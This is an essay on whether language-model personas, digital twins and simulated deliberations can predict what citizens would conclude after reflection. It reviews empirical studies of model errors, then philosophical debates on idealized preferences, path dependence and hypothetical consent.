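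The personas agreed with each other far more than the public did. All of them preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave payments as a way to help working parents, compared with 61 percent of the public. They also often got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons, such as older against younger people, GPT-6-sol's personas matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with ten ties.

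More detail about each persona helped only up to a point. The average gap was 41 points with no profile, 30 with four demographic facts, and 31 with the full life story. In a version that used the surveys' original questions, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of answers almost half the time. Two real people with the same traits in common did so between 4 and 8 percent of the time. A system like this would have trouble distinguishing Dale from other delivery drivers his age.

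### Reproducing the effect of a briefing

A model that misjudges people's initial opinions might still correctly predict how those opinions would change. Wali and Tayyab tested this using America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas with 526 participants. They built a persona of each participant from 13 facts about them. A model answered questions as each persona, then read a balanced briefing and answered them again without seeing its first answers. Five of the questions measured hostility to the other party on a scale from 0 to 10, with statements such as "They are not thinking clearly".

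| | Average change in hostility | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Rigidity |

Reversal means the personas changed in the opposite direction from the people, overshoot means they changed in the same direction but too much, and rigidity means they hardly changed. A government that relied on GPT-5.1 might conclude that balanced information makes partisans hate each other more. If it relied on Llama, it would overestimate how much a briefing would help.

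The overshoot is probably smaller than the table suggests. One of the five statements is complimentary, crediting the other side with "good reasons". The human participants' agreement with it rose by 1.01 points after the weekend, but the average counts this as a rise in hostility. If we reverse the sign for that statement, the human change becomes −0.62 and Gemini's becomes −1.31, so Gemini overshot by a factor of about two instead of more than six. GPT-5.1's change is still positive, at +0.53.

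Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about subjects such as pasta, chess and gardening. Hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Wali and Tayyab infer that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal, which seems right. But irrelevant text also softened the personas' answers, so more than half of Gemini's shift after the real briefing may have been unrelated to the arguments in it.

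Wali and Tayyab attribute this to the models following a stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. This explanation fits GPT-5.1 fairly well. When the questions named the parties, its personas became more hostile to the opposing party and much less hostile to their own. The explanation fits Gemini less well, because the personas that Wali and Tayyab say favour their own party agreed more with criticisms of it after the briefing.

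For a council, the results on policy questions matter more than those on hostility. GPT-5.1's personas moved in the opposite direction from the real participants on 12 of 47 policy questions, which is better than guessing but would still be a poor basis for a decision. Predicting how individuals will change is harder still. On the hostility questions, the typical participant's answer moved up or down by about two points, but most of these changes cancelled out in the average, so a model could predict the average exactly without correctly predicting who became more or less hostile.

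The study has several limits. The profiles contained little detail, three of the models played only 100 personas each, and every model had to reply with a single number. GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning switched off. The tests date from December 2025 and January 2026, and AI companies have released much stronger models since.

The personas also read only a briefing, while the people deliberated for a weekend. DeepSeek's shift of almost zero could be roughly correct for people who only read the briefing, given the experiments Fishkin and colleagues cite on information without discussion. A fairer test would compare the personas with such a group.

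### Reproducing the effect of discussion

Jang and colleagues had their Korean personas debate a question for three rounds in groups of six, with three on each side. Between 41 and 50 percent of the agents changed sides, depending on the model. To test whether the debate had caused this, the researchers reran the same groups as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier statements. Between 39 and 44 percent still changed sides, and in five of the six models the groups ended with almost the same split as before.

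The agents' starting positions also made little difference. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol's groups ended with similar positions whether all six agents began on one side, all six on the other, or three on each. Some groups ended with a majority for a position none of their members held at the start. This looks more like drift towards the model's default answer than persuasion.

Real people can change their minds without a discussion, as the Australian jurors on the Bloomfield Track did. So the sealed monologues show that discussion had little effect on the agents, but not that the agents' final opinions were wrong. To test that, the researchers needed a real deliberation to compare those opinions with.

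### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of people who answered the first survey, and chose them to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each agent read a short summary of both sides' arguments and then debated in a group of six.

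The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side:

| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
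| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The real panel ended with a clear majority for resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. A prediction of no change from the first survey would have been off by about two points, while the closest model was off by ten.

The simple forecast that nobody will change their mind would do badly elsewhere because, as Hewitt and colleagues note, deliberative polls fairly often produce substantial changes in average opinion. It is still the obvious standard of comparison, since a simulation that can't beat it isn't yet predicting where reflection would lead.

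Opinion on the real panel changed a lot, even though the percentages stayed steady. The share of members who were undecided fell from 35.8 percent at the start to 3.3 percent at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 percent, and support for halting rose from about 28 to 39 percent. The deliberation mainly helped undecided people make up their minds, so a good simulation would have to predict which side they would join.

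The agents' failure doesn't seem to come from a lack of information. When asked directly, all six models correctly reported that the panel had recommended resuming construction. Giving the reactors a fictional name, so that this information wouldn't affect the results, brought no model more than two points closer to the real panel.

In all six models, agents were also less likely to accept an argument from a fellow participant than the same argument with no source. The researchers showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only who had supposedly made it. With GPT-6-sol, 93 percent of the agents switched sides when the argument appeared as their own previous statement, 75 percent when it had no source, 34 percent when it came from an expert, and 18 percent when it came from another participant. A simulated assembly of such agents therefore loses much of the benefit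 of a real one, which comes from participants considering each other's arguments.

The simulated agents had five facts about each person and read summaries of about 340 Korean characters per side, while the panel had study materials, expert presentations and three days together. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and all ran with reasoning switched off. The committee never released individual answers from the later surveys, so the researchers could compare only totals.

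### Knowing where people start

In one version of the Shin-Kori experiment, each agent was given the side its real counterpart had taken in the first survey. Five of the six models then ended with a narrow majority for resuming construction. The improvement came mostly from agents repeating the side they had been given, so it isn't evidence that the models were better at predicting reflection. The result does suggest that a system should ask people for their current views before predicting their views after reflection.

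Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence for this in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each person. When given the person's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no significant bias on average. When the models had to guess the starting opinion from demographics and personality, all six failed. Leaving demographics and personality out of the profiles made no consistent difference.

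Predictions with no average bias can still be inaccurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The typical prediction was off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which people often kept their beliefs after getting new information, or changed them only slightly. The models also ranked comments by how convincing a person would find them, but these rankings were almost unrelated to the person's own.

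A test with real changes of mind produced similar results. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took 3,016 pairs of replies and asked eight models to judge each reply separately. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Some of its errors may have occurred because the poster never read one of the replies.

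People were more likely to change their minds after replies that added something new, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Chen and colleagues also found that the models agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters. If a council gets the same prediction from three models, it should therefore not treat this as three independent confirmations.

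### Digital twins

Perhaps the models need to know more about each person. A digital twin is a simulation of one individual, usually built from interviews or hundreds of earlier answers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that a team led by Joon Sung Park built agents of 1,052 people from interviews and surveys. The agents reproduced answers to a separate survey 86 percent as well as the people themselves did when they took it again. Agents built from demographics alone reached 74 percent.

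Another project, Twin-2K-500, collected more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Its twins predicted further answers with an average accuracy of 71.7 percent, compared with about 82 percent for people repeating their own answers.

However, a system can achieve high accuracy by predicting what is typical of a population. If 70 percent of residents favour free buses, a system that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 70 percent of the time but does not identify who disagrees. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this problem in personality tests, where many models had low average errors because their predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population.

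Wang and colleagues reconstructed twelve psychology experiments from Twin-2K-500 to see whether digital twins could predict individual people's answers. One experiment tested how the framing of a choice affects people's answers. The average effect was fairly close in the two groups, at 0.76 standard deviations among the people and 0.94 among their twins. But the twins' answers were almost useless for predicting which people would answer above or below their group's average. The correlation was 0.003, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

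Wang and colleagues then tried a subject that should suit the models better: what Democrats and Republicans think of each other. The best correlation, from GPT-5.4, rose to 0.22. Newer models were consistently better at matching group averages, but not consistently better at predicting individuals. The individual correlation fell slightly between two versions of Qwen, for example. Stronger models may still predict individuals much better, but progress on averages isn't good evidence that they will.

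Better use of the same data brings small gains. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, improved accuracy by 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points by reorganizing people's past answers into their background, how they make decisions and how they evaluate things. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that works for new people and new products, but only within a single task about prices. Predicting what Dale would think after studying a tax for a month requires extrapolating much further, and these datasets contain no record of what people concluded after studying any subject for that long.

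### Digital representatives

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, came closer to simulating deliberation. They trained models on the opinions and critiques of 1,828 people from experiments with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for group members to critique. The models then wrote critiques on behalf of 462 other people, on questions that weren't in the training data.

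Each representative received the opinion its person had already written on the question, so it only had to predict how that person would respond to a draft. In one example, a man accepted a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave the country if it was too severe. The larger trained model generated a response that made the same point. The smaller one generated a response that agreed with the draft and said the draft captured "the nuances of the issue well".

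When the trained representatives' critiques replaced everyone's own, the revised statements were about as acceptable to the group as those based on the real critiques. But another model estimated how acceptable they were, and Jarrett and colleagues say that real people's endorsement would be a firmer test.

Jarrett and colleagues count a representative as equivalent to the person it represents if the group's decision satisfies members' own preferences equally well with either one. But they also observed that the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques, so a representative could misstate an unusual objection and still score well, because the mediator would have ignored the real one too. Someone with a minority view would have good reason to want a stricter test. They intend the representatives for simulations that help people design better procedures, and do not propose them as substitutes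 for human accountability.

### Checking a prediction about reflection that never happens

An election forecast gets tested on election day, but nothing similar happens to a prediction of what Dale would conclude after a month's thought. If he never takes the month, there is no answer to compare it with. If the council pays him to take it, it can check the prediction, but it then has his real answer and no longer needs one. (Even then, a different month might have led him to a different conclusion.)

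The council can check predictions for a group, though, if some of its members do deliberate. Wali and Tayyab recommend first running a small deliberative poll on the subject and comparing its results with the simulation. Suppose the model predicts that 60 percent of 10,000 residents would favour free buses after deliberating. The council then chooses 200 other residents at random, records the model's predictions for them, and gives them a weekend to study and discuss the plan. The model predicted 61 percent support in this group, but 49 percent support the plan after deliberating.

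Wang and colleagues explain a standard way to combine the two sources, called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = λ × (average prediction for the 10,000) + average of (real answer − λ × prediction) for the 200

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the predictions get. With λ at 1, the estimate is 60 + (49 − 61) = 48 percent. With λ at 0, the council ignores the model and reports the deliberators' 49 percent. The correction removes the model's average error, which is valuable if the model is badly biased. In the experiment on political parties, 500 real answers cut GPT-5.4's average error from 26 points to 4.

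How much the model adds to the deliberators' own answers depends on the correlation, ρ, between its predictions and real answers. With n deliberators and N other residents, the model can reduce the estimate's variance by at most a fraction ρ² / (1 + n/N). For the council's 200 deliberators and 10,000 simulated residents, a ρ of 0.7 would make the deliberators as informative as about 385. A ρ of 0.2, close to the best that Wang and colleagues found on political parties, would make them as informative as 208.

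Even a good correction wouldn't show what Dale himself would think. Suppose the model gave a group of deliberators a 70 percent chance each of favouring the plan, and 70 percent of them did favour it. The council could then reasonably expect the same of similar residents, but it couldn't tell whether Dale would be among the 70 percent.

The deliberators also have to resemble everyone else. People with long working hours are probably less likely to attend, so a correction that is right for those who do could be wrong for people like Dale. Paying participants enough to replace their wages would help.

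The council would also need new deliberators for each new issue, because a model's errors differ from one question to the next. Wali and Tayyab suggest scaling down a model that overshoots, but in their own results the right correction for one question would not work for another. On whether opponents are "not thinking clearly", Gemini's answers fell by 3.25 points and the participants' by 1.41. On whether opponents "just don't know enough", Gemini's fell by 1.18 and the participants' by 0.01. Dividing Gemini's changes by 2.3 would correct the first prediction but leave the second far too large.

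### Simulations as a source of arguments

Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated deliberation to find arguments instead of predicting conclusions. Their agents represented the Korean public poorly but produced varied reasons on both sides. If a simulated night-shift worker points out that free buses don't help people who finish work after the last bus, residents can judge the point on its merits, however few of them would have raised it themselves.

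For this purpose, the agents should answer in their own words. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies that used language models to simulate people and found that only four relied mainly on free text. They argue that open answers can reveal minority views and concerns that researchers didn't anticipate, as they do in surveys of people. Open answers can also show which questions are confusing, so a council could use them to improve its questionnaire before interviewing anyone.

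This use still needs testing. Jang and colleagues had no record of the public's arguments to compare with their agents', so they couldn't tell which ones the agents had missed. Gaps seem likely, because personas with similar profiles tend to give the same answers, and the models that Chen and colleagues tested undervalued the new points that change people's minds.

A council could test its list of simulated arguments by having a group of residents discuss the bus plan without seeing the list, then counting how many of their reasons were already on it. Before finalizing the briefing, it should also have someone check the facts in each argument and should let residents add arguments of their own.

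## Whether there is one conclusion a person would have reached

Suppose Dale did get a free month to study the Washington tax, and in that month he read a booklet on school budgets and met a neighbour whose employer was planning to leave the state. He might end up wanting to keep the tax if he read the booklet first, but wanting to repeal it if he met the neighbour first. A perfect model could predict his conclusion in each case. But there may be no correct answer to what Dale would have concluded unless we specify which version of the month we mean.

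Philosophers ran into this problem well before anyone could build such a model, because several had defined what is good for a person as what she would want if she knew enough.

### What an informed person would want

These definitions start from the fact that people often want things that are bad for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Full-information theories, like Dahl's definition of an interest, define her good by what a better-informed version of her would want instead of what she actually wants.

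The theories differ in how much they improve the person. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the relevant facts available in their own time. Peter Railton, in "Facts and Values" (1986), imagines someone with complete, vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances who makes no mistakes in reasoning, and asks what she would want her actual, less informed self to want. A fully informed Dale, for example, would have no use for a month of studying tax policy but might well want the real Dale to have one.

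David Lewis's theory is about value in general. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, he says that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. According to Sobel, Lewis's ideal person needs a perfectly accurate imagination but doesn't have to know every fact. Lewis also has to say who "we" are, since people might value different things even under ideal conditions.

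It isn't obvious why an actual person should care what their ideal self wants, and the philosopher David Enoch presses this objection with the example of a watch. Cleaning a watch and changing its battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a better watch tracks it more accurately. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to repair the watch. Enoch argues that if people's wishes are what make things good for them, there is similarly no reason to improve the wishes first.

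Sobel replies that the improvement tracks what each option would really be like. The woman wants a marriage that exists only in her imagination, so in a sense she doesn't want the one she would get. This seems right, and it explains why information matters without assuming that anyone already knows what is good for her.

The watch comparison also bears on prediction. If two well-kept watches disagree, at least one is wrong. If two well-informed versions of Dale disagree about the tax because one has a false figure for school funding, one of them is wrong too. But if they agree on every fact and differ over how much the schools matter compared with the jobs, a full-information theory has nothing further to check them against.

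### Order, presentation and change

David Velleman criticized Brandt's theory in 1988, arguing that a person's response to a fact depends on how someone presents it. The same levy can be described as $8 a month or $96 a year. A resident could learn about unaffordable bus fares from a column of figures or from a photograph of a hospital cleaner walking home at night. Brandt asks for vivid presentation, but different vivid presentations can affect her differently. Showing her all of them wouldn't remove the problem, because the order in which she saw them could also affect her response.

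Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach was "unworkable", although by 2009 he considered accounts based on informed desires the most plausible available. In one of his examples, a woman comparing all her possible first kisses would have to experience each as someone who had never kissed anybody, which she can do only once. She could perhaps forget each kiss before the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is unclear why anyone should trust her preferences after that.

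Ice creams are much easier to compare than whole lives. Sobel suggests cleansing the taster's palate between flavours and varying the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever comes first. These precautions work because eating one flavour barely changes the taster. Connie Rosati argues that whole lives are different. In a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Norlin (1995) says that Rosati contrasts a life of sympathetic attention to other people with a life of resolute obtuseness. Choosing either one means developing certain sensibilities or stifling them. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible.

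Rosati also doubts that the actual person has a reason to listen to her adviser, the fully informed version of herself. A woman might freely tell her friends what is wrong with them. Her adviser has to feel for the friends to understand how much this hurts them. If the woman doesn't feel for them herself, the adviser's wishes might not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self is obsessed with it. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that people's ideals are part of what motivates them. If the woman already wishes she were kinder, the advice appeals to something she cares about. If she has no such wish, Rosati's objection still stands.

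A person can even end up preferring the option she rejected, whichever one she chooses. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who would prefer to be single if she got married and to be married if she stayed single. Each version of her would be well informed about her own life and would recommend the other life instead.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about this beforehand will probably consider the book brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. She can predict the change perfectly and still not know whether a process for discovering what she really values should include the book. Carlsmith also suggests that reading the same books in a different order could leave a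 person with very different values.

### Idealizing less

Many of these objections depend on extreme demands. A person can form a view on bus fares without sampling every possible life, and Dale would still be recognizably Dale after a month studying tax policy. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require people to know everything about their options. A theory could instead be based on what someone would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

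Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He offers a rough measure of how far such an idealization goes. The distance is short if the actual person would readily agree once someone explained the conclusion, medium if she would need long education and argument, and long if she would find it incomprehensible. He thinks people acting on a friend's behalf should stop at short distance, because they are bad at extrapolating further and too fond of interfering.

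Modest idealization largely answers the worry that the idealized person would be too different from the real one. It does less to stop the order and presentation of information from affecting the conclusion, and in one respect it makes the problem worse. Two people who had learned everything would have the same information, but in a month Dale can read perhaps ten of several hundred reports and talk to a few dozen people, so his conclusion also depends on which reports and which people. Making the imagined Dale more like the real one therefore makes his conclusion depend more on the choice of path.

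### What all the paths agree on

Carlsmith's best defense of idealization is that the paths may lead to many of the same conclusions. Hardly any informed versions of him would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake, even if those versions disagree about much else. Similarly, every version of Dale might reject a tax that raised no money, even if they disagreed about the real tax.

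In his proposal, Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable or random, and "muddle" for cases where they contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. He wants the AI to act where people's wishes converge, and to leave the options open where those wishes depend on decisions people have not yet made. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI "does not guess". He also wants it to require much stronger agreement before steering people towards something than before holding them back.

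A government that holds back is still making a decision. If a city postpones a traffic charge because informed opinion is too hard to predict, drivers avoid the charge and people who live beside the main road go on breathing the fumes. Leaving options open is sensible when delay does little harm or when acting would be hard to undo, but it favours whoever benefits from the current arrangement.

Somebody also has to decide which paths count. A month of reading propaganda shouldn't count, but reasonable people could disagree about Carlsmith's novel. Asking which paths an informed person would choose doesn't help much. Carlsmith compares it to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure. A path also can't qualify just because the people who follow it approve of it afterwards, since successful brainwashing would pass that test.

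Adding a path to the list can lower but never raise the number of people who reach the same conclusion on every path. Everybody would have a settled view if the list had only one path, and almost nobody would if it were long enough.

### From one person to a whole public

When a public deliberates, early speakers influence later ones, so a small difference at the beginning can grow. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, found evidence of this in two experiments with 4,581 people. According to SciTechDaily, the researchers divided more than 2,000 Democrats and Republicans among ten isolated "worlds" and asked them about unfamiliar political and cultural issues. People in two of the worlds answered privately, while those in the other eight could see how each party was leaning so far.

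The parties divided much more sharply when people could see the running totals, but which party took which side was partly luck. Republicans could adopt a position and Democrats oppose it in one world, while the reverse happened in another. A researcher who had seen only one world might have attributed the division to each party's deep values.

These people saw totals and heard no arguments, so none of the worlds would count as a fair deliberation. The balanced briefings and private final answers of deliberative polls should weaken such cascades. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) measured persuasion within small groups in a large randomized deliberation and did not find the polarization that many studies of small groups would suggest. Group composition can still matter, since it affects what people learn.

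O'Flynn and Sood point out that if group composition affects opinion, the published result could have been different had the organizers assigned the same participants to different groups. Forty people can form four groups of ten in nearly 200 billion billion ways, and the organizers see the outcome of only one. O'Flynn and Sood recommend that organizers who don't balance the groups model the effect of composition, simulate the other assignments and report the whole distribution of results.

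The order of topics may matter too. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports on a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, about airport expansion and revenue sharing. A randomly chosen half of the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half started with revenue sharing. O'Flynn and Sood read the results as evidence that the order may have affected both what people learned and how their attitudes changed. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* reports that discussion accounted for most of the change in views on revenue sharing but had a smaller effect on views about the airport, probably because people had already heard and talked about that issue a lot.

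If this holds more widely, the path matters most on issues people haven't thought about. Unfortunately, those are also the issues on which a government has most reason to ask what people would conclude if they thought about them. The briefing is another source of variation, as the Dutch experiments with the choice questionnaire showed.

### A majority that depends on the path

Imagine a city of 200,000 adults that is considering a charge for driving into the centre. Supporters and opponents have approved several versions of a deliberation as fair. They all contain the same facts, but some begin with air quality and others with the cost to drivers. Suppose a perfect model knows how every resident would respond to each version:

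| Residents | Share | If air quality comes first | If cost comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support on every fair path | 45% | Support | Support |
| Oppose on every fair path | 40% | Oppose | Oppose |
| Depends on the path | 15% | Support | Oppose |
| Total support | | 60% | 45% |

Other versions, such as those that mix the two subjects, fall in between. The charge has a majority if and only if more than a third of the path-dependent residents support it. So there is no single answer to whether an informed majority would support the charge, even though the model has made no mistakes.

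Unlike sampling error, which a larger sample would reduce, the 15-point gap between the two versions would remain even if every adult took part in both experiments. Such a test is impossible, because nobody can go through the second experiment without remembering the first.

An individual's conclusion can depend on the path without making the majority uncertain. Suppose the 15 percent is made up of 9 percent of residents who side with whichever argument they hear first and 6 percent who side against it. Support would then be 54 percent if air quality came first and 51 percent if cost did. The city could say that an informed majority would favour the charge in either order, though it couldn't say what each of those residents would conclude. Anyone about to call a majority undetermined should first check whether the path-dependent people move together.

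The result of averaging the paths depends on how many versions of each kind the organizers wrote, so giving each version equal weight isn't neutral. With one version of each kind, the average is 52.5 percent and the charge has a majority. If the organizers had written three versions that began with cost and only one that began with air quality, the average would be 48.75 percent, short of a majority, even though nobody's response to any version would have changed.

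### Reporting a range

An honest aggregator should report that support was between 45 and 60 percent on the fair paths it tried, describe those paths, and explain why support varied. For the traffic charge, the most useful finding would probably be that majority support depends on whether people hear about air quality or the cost first. Councillors would then know that neither side can claim that the informed public supports it.

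If the aggregator reported a single figure of 57 percent, the issue would have been decided on behalf of 30,000 path-dependent residents. The official who approved the briefing might have decided it, or the company that built the system. If a language model put air quality first by default and no one noticed, nobody in particular would have decided it. Carlsmith says that once idealized versions of a person diverge, choosing which to follow is increasingly "an act of creation, rather than an attempt at discovery". A person can reasonably make that choice for herself, but when an aggregator makes it for a city and reports the result as a prediction, residents can't tell that there was a choice.

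Real researchers would also have less information than the perfect model would provide. An experiment that varied the order, like the one a council could run on its bus interviews, might find 60 percent support with one order and 45 percent with the other, but it would not show which residents would answer differently. The two totals imply that at least 15 percent of people would change their answer depending on the order. The figure could be as high as 95 percent, if only 5 percent would support the charge in both orders and nobody would oppose it in both. That extreme is very unlikely, but the aggregator should present the 15 percent as a minimum.

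Ranges can be manipulated as well. An opponent of a popular measure could keep proposing new versions of the deliberation until one produced less than 50 percent support, then announce that the majority was undetermined. The two sides should therefore agree on the versions in advance and prefer ones that differ in arbitrary ways, such as which of two equally relevant subjects comes first. If support depends on an arbitrary difference, neither side has grounds to say that its version was the right one.

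Many ranges would still show whether a majority supports a proposal. If support for free buses ranged from 62 to 71 percent across six fair versions of the deliberation, the council would have much better evidence of an informed majority than from a single deliberation with 66 percent support. Where the range includes 50 percent, the aggregator could look for a related proposal on which the versions agree. Perhaps 70 percent of residents would support a one-year trial of the traffic charge whichever subject came first.

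### Reflection that people actually did

Ruth's month of thinking about the Washington tax could also have gone differently. If her brother-in-law had been a teacher with a class of 35 instead of a man worried about businesses leaving, she might have reached the same view more easily, or become complacent and never tested it. With different library books, she might have reached the opposite view. Her conclusion was no more inevitable than Dale's would have been, and neither were the conclusions of the voters who deliberated in Dallas.

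Ruth did reflect, though, and her particular path led to a particular conclusion, so there is a fact about what she thinks. Recording her answer doesn't require assuming that she would have thought the same after any other month of reflection. A problem arises only if the aggregator also treats her answer as what Dale, or the whole state, would have concluded. Deliberative polls are used to make this kind of claim about the public.

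People can actually reflect and still reach a conclusion by an unfair path, as Elena's one-sided reading about the tax showed. If an aggregator presented even a balanced briefing to every resident in the same order, thousands of people could sincerely reach a conclusion that another order would have reversed. The city should therefore vary the order for people who actually deliberate, too.

Once Ruth knows about her path, she can also check whether it influenced her view. Suppose she learns from the aggregator that people who began with the school budget, as she did, mostly wanted to keep the tax, while people who began with business closures mostly wanted repeal. This gives her a reason to go back to the arguments about businesses and ask whether she passed over them too quickly because she had already made up her mind. It doesn't prove her wrong, since the other group's path was no better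 than hers. She might change her view, or keep it and be able to say why the order shouldn't have mattered.

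## Whether a correct prediction could replace reflection that happened

Suppose there is a single conclusion Dale would have reached about the Washington tax, and a machine can always find it. No existing system comes close, and Jang and colleagues say their results are evidence against letting simulated participants stand in for the public in policy decisions. Frequent errors are already reason enough not to rely on predictions, so we assume a perfect predictor to see whether there are other objections.

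In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", a supercomputer called Multivac briefly interviews one voter and then decides who will run the country. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, use the story to ask why a sufficiently good machine shouldn't replace voting. Unlike Multivac, the predictor in this section only reports what each citizen would choose with an adequate understanding of the issue.

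### The argument for replacement

The case for relying on such a machine has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Public input has authority over a decision because it is what citizens would choose with an adequate understanding.
2. The predictor supplies exactly what citizens would choose with an adequate understanding.
3. So citizens don't need to reflect, because their reflection would only reveal what the predictor can already report.

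The thought experiment assumes the second premise is true, so the argument depends on the first, especially the word "because". The conclusion follows if authority comes only from what informed citizens would choose, but not if it also depends on something citizens do, which even a perfect prediction would leave out.

Many philosophers have held views close to the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes a common kind of theory in which social arrangements are legitimate if idealized versions of the people living under them would agree to them. These idealized people might be better informed or more impartial.

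The main practical reason to replace reflection with prediction is that reflection takes time. If each of a city's 200,000 adults spent 40 hours studying one proposal, they would spend 8 million hours in total, or about 4,000 years of full-time work. A city decides many things each year. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) suggests that personal digital twins could reduce this time by combining what a citizen has already said she wants with information about each new proposal.

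The people who do find time to reflect are also unusual. According to Revel and Pénigaud, only about 8 to 13 percent of people invited to a citizens' assembly typically accept. A perfect predictor would include everyone who declined.

Finally, mini-publics already speak for people who didn't take part and whose reflection is only hypothetical. Anyone who trusts a mini-public but not the predictor therefore needs a reason other than accuracy. But someone could consistently want both to be only advisory, as most mini-publics are.

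Some people might welcome replacement. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51 percent of Europeans, 40 percent of Americans and 31 percent of Britons supported replacing at least some politicians with AI.

### An agreement that nobody made

The best-known objection to relying on hypothetical choices comes from a debate about justice. The philosopher John Rawls defended two principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents, tastes or ambitions. Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker version of an actual one.

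In Dworkin's example, two people playing poker find mid-hand that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, and the other refuses because he knows he is going to win. He would certainly have agreed to a rule that such hands be thrown in if somebody had raised it before the game, but nobody did, so he isn't breaking an agreement. The first player can still argue that the rule is fair. If it is, the imaginary agreement adds nothing to the argument.

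If Dale would have decided to keep the tax because schools need the money, the schools' need is a reason to keep it. The prediction is a sign that good reasons exist, since they would have convinced him, but it isn't a commitment on his part.

Dworkin also imagines that he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he discovered that it was valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell at that price on Wednesday. A supporter of the predictor can reply that the cases differ, because Dworkin knew less on Monday than on Wednesday, whereas the imagined Dale knows more than the real one.

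In another of Dworkin's cases, hypothetical consent does matter. A doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think the man would agree to a transfusion. This helps justify the transfusion, even if the man later condemns it after a religious conversion. He lost nothing by not being asked, because he would have said yes at the time.

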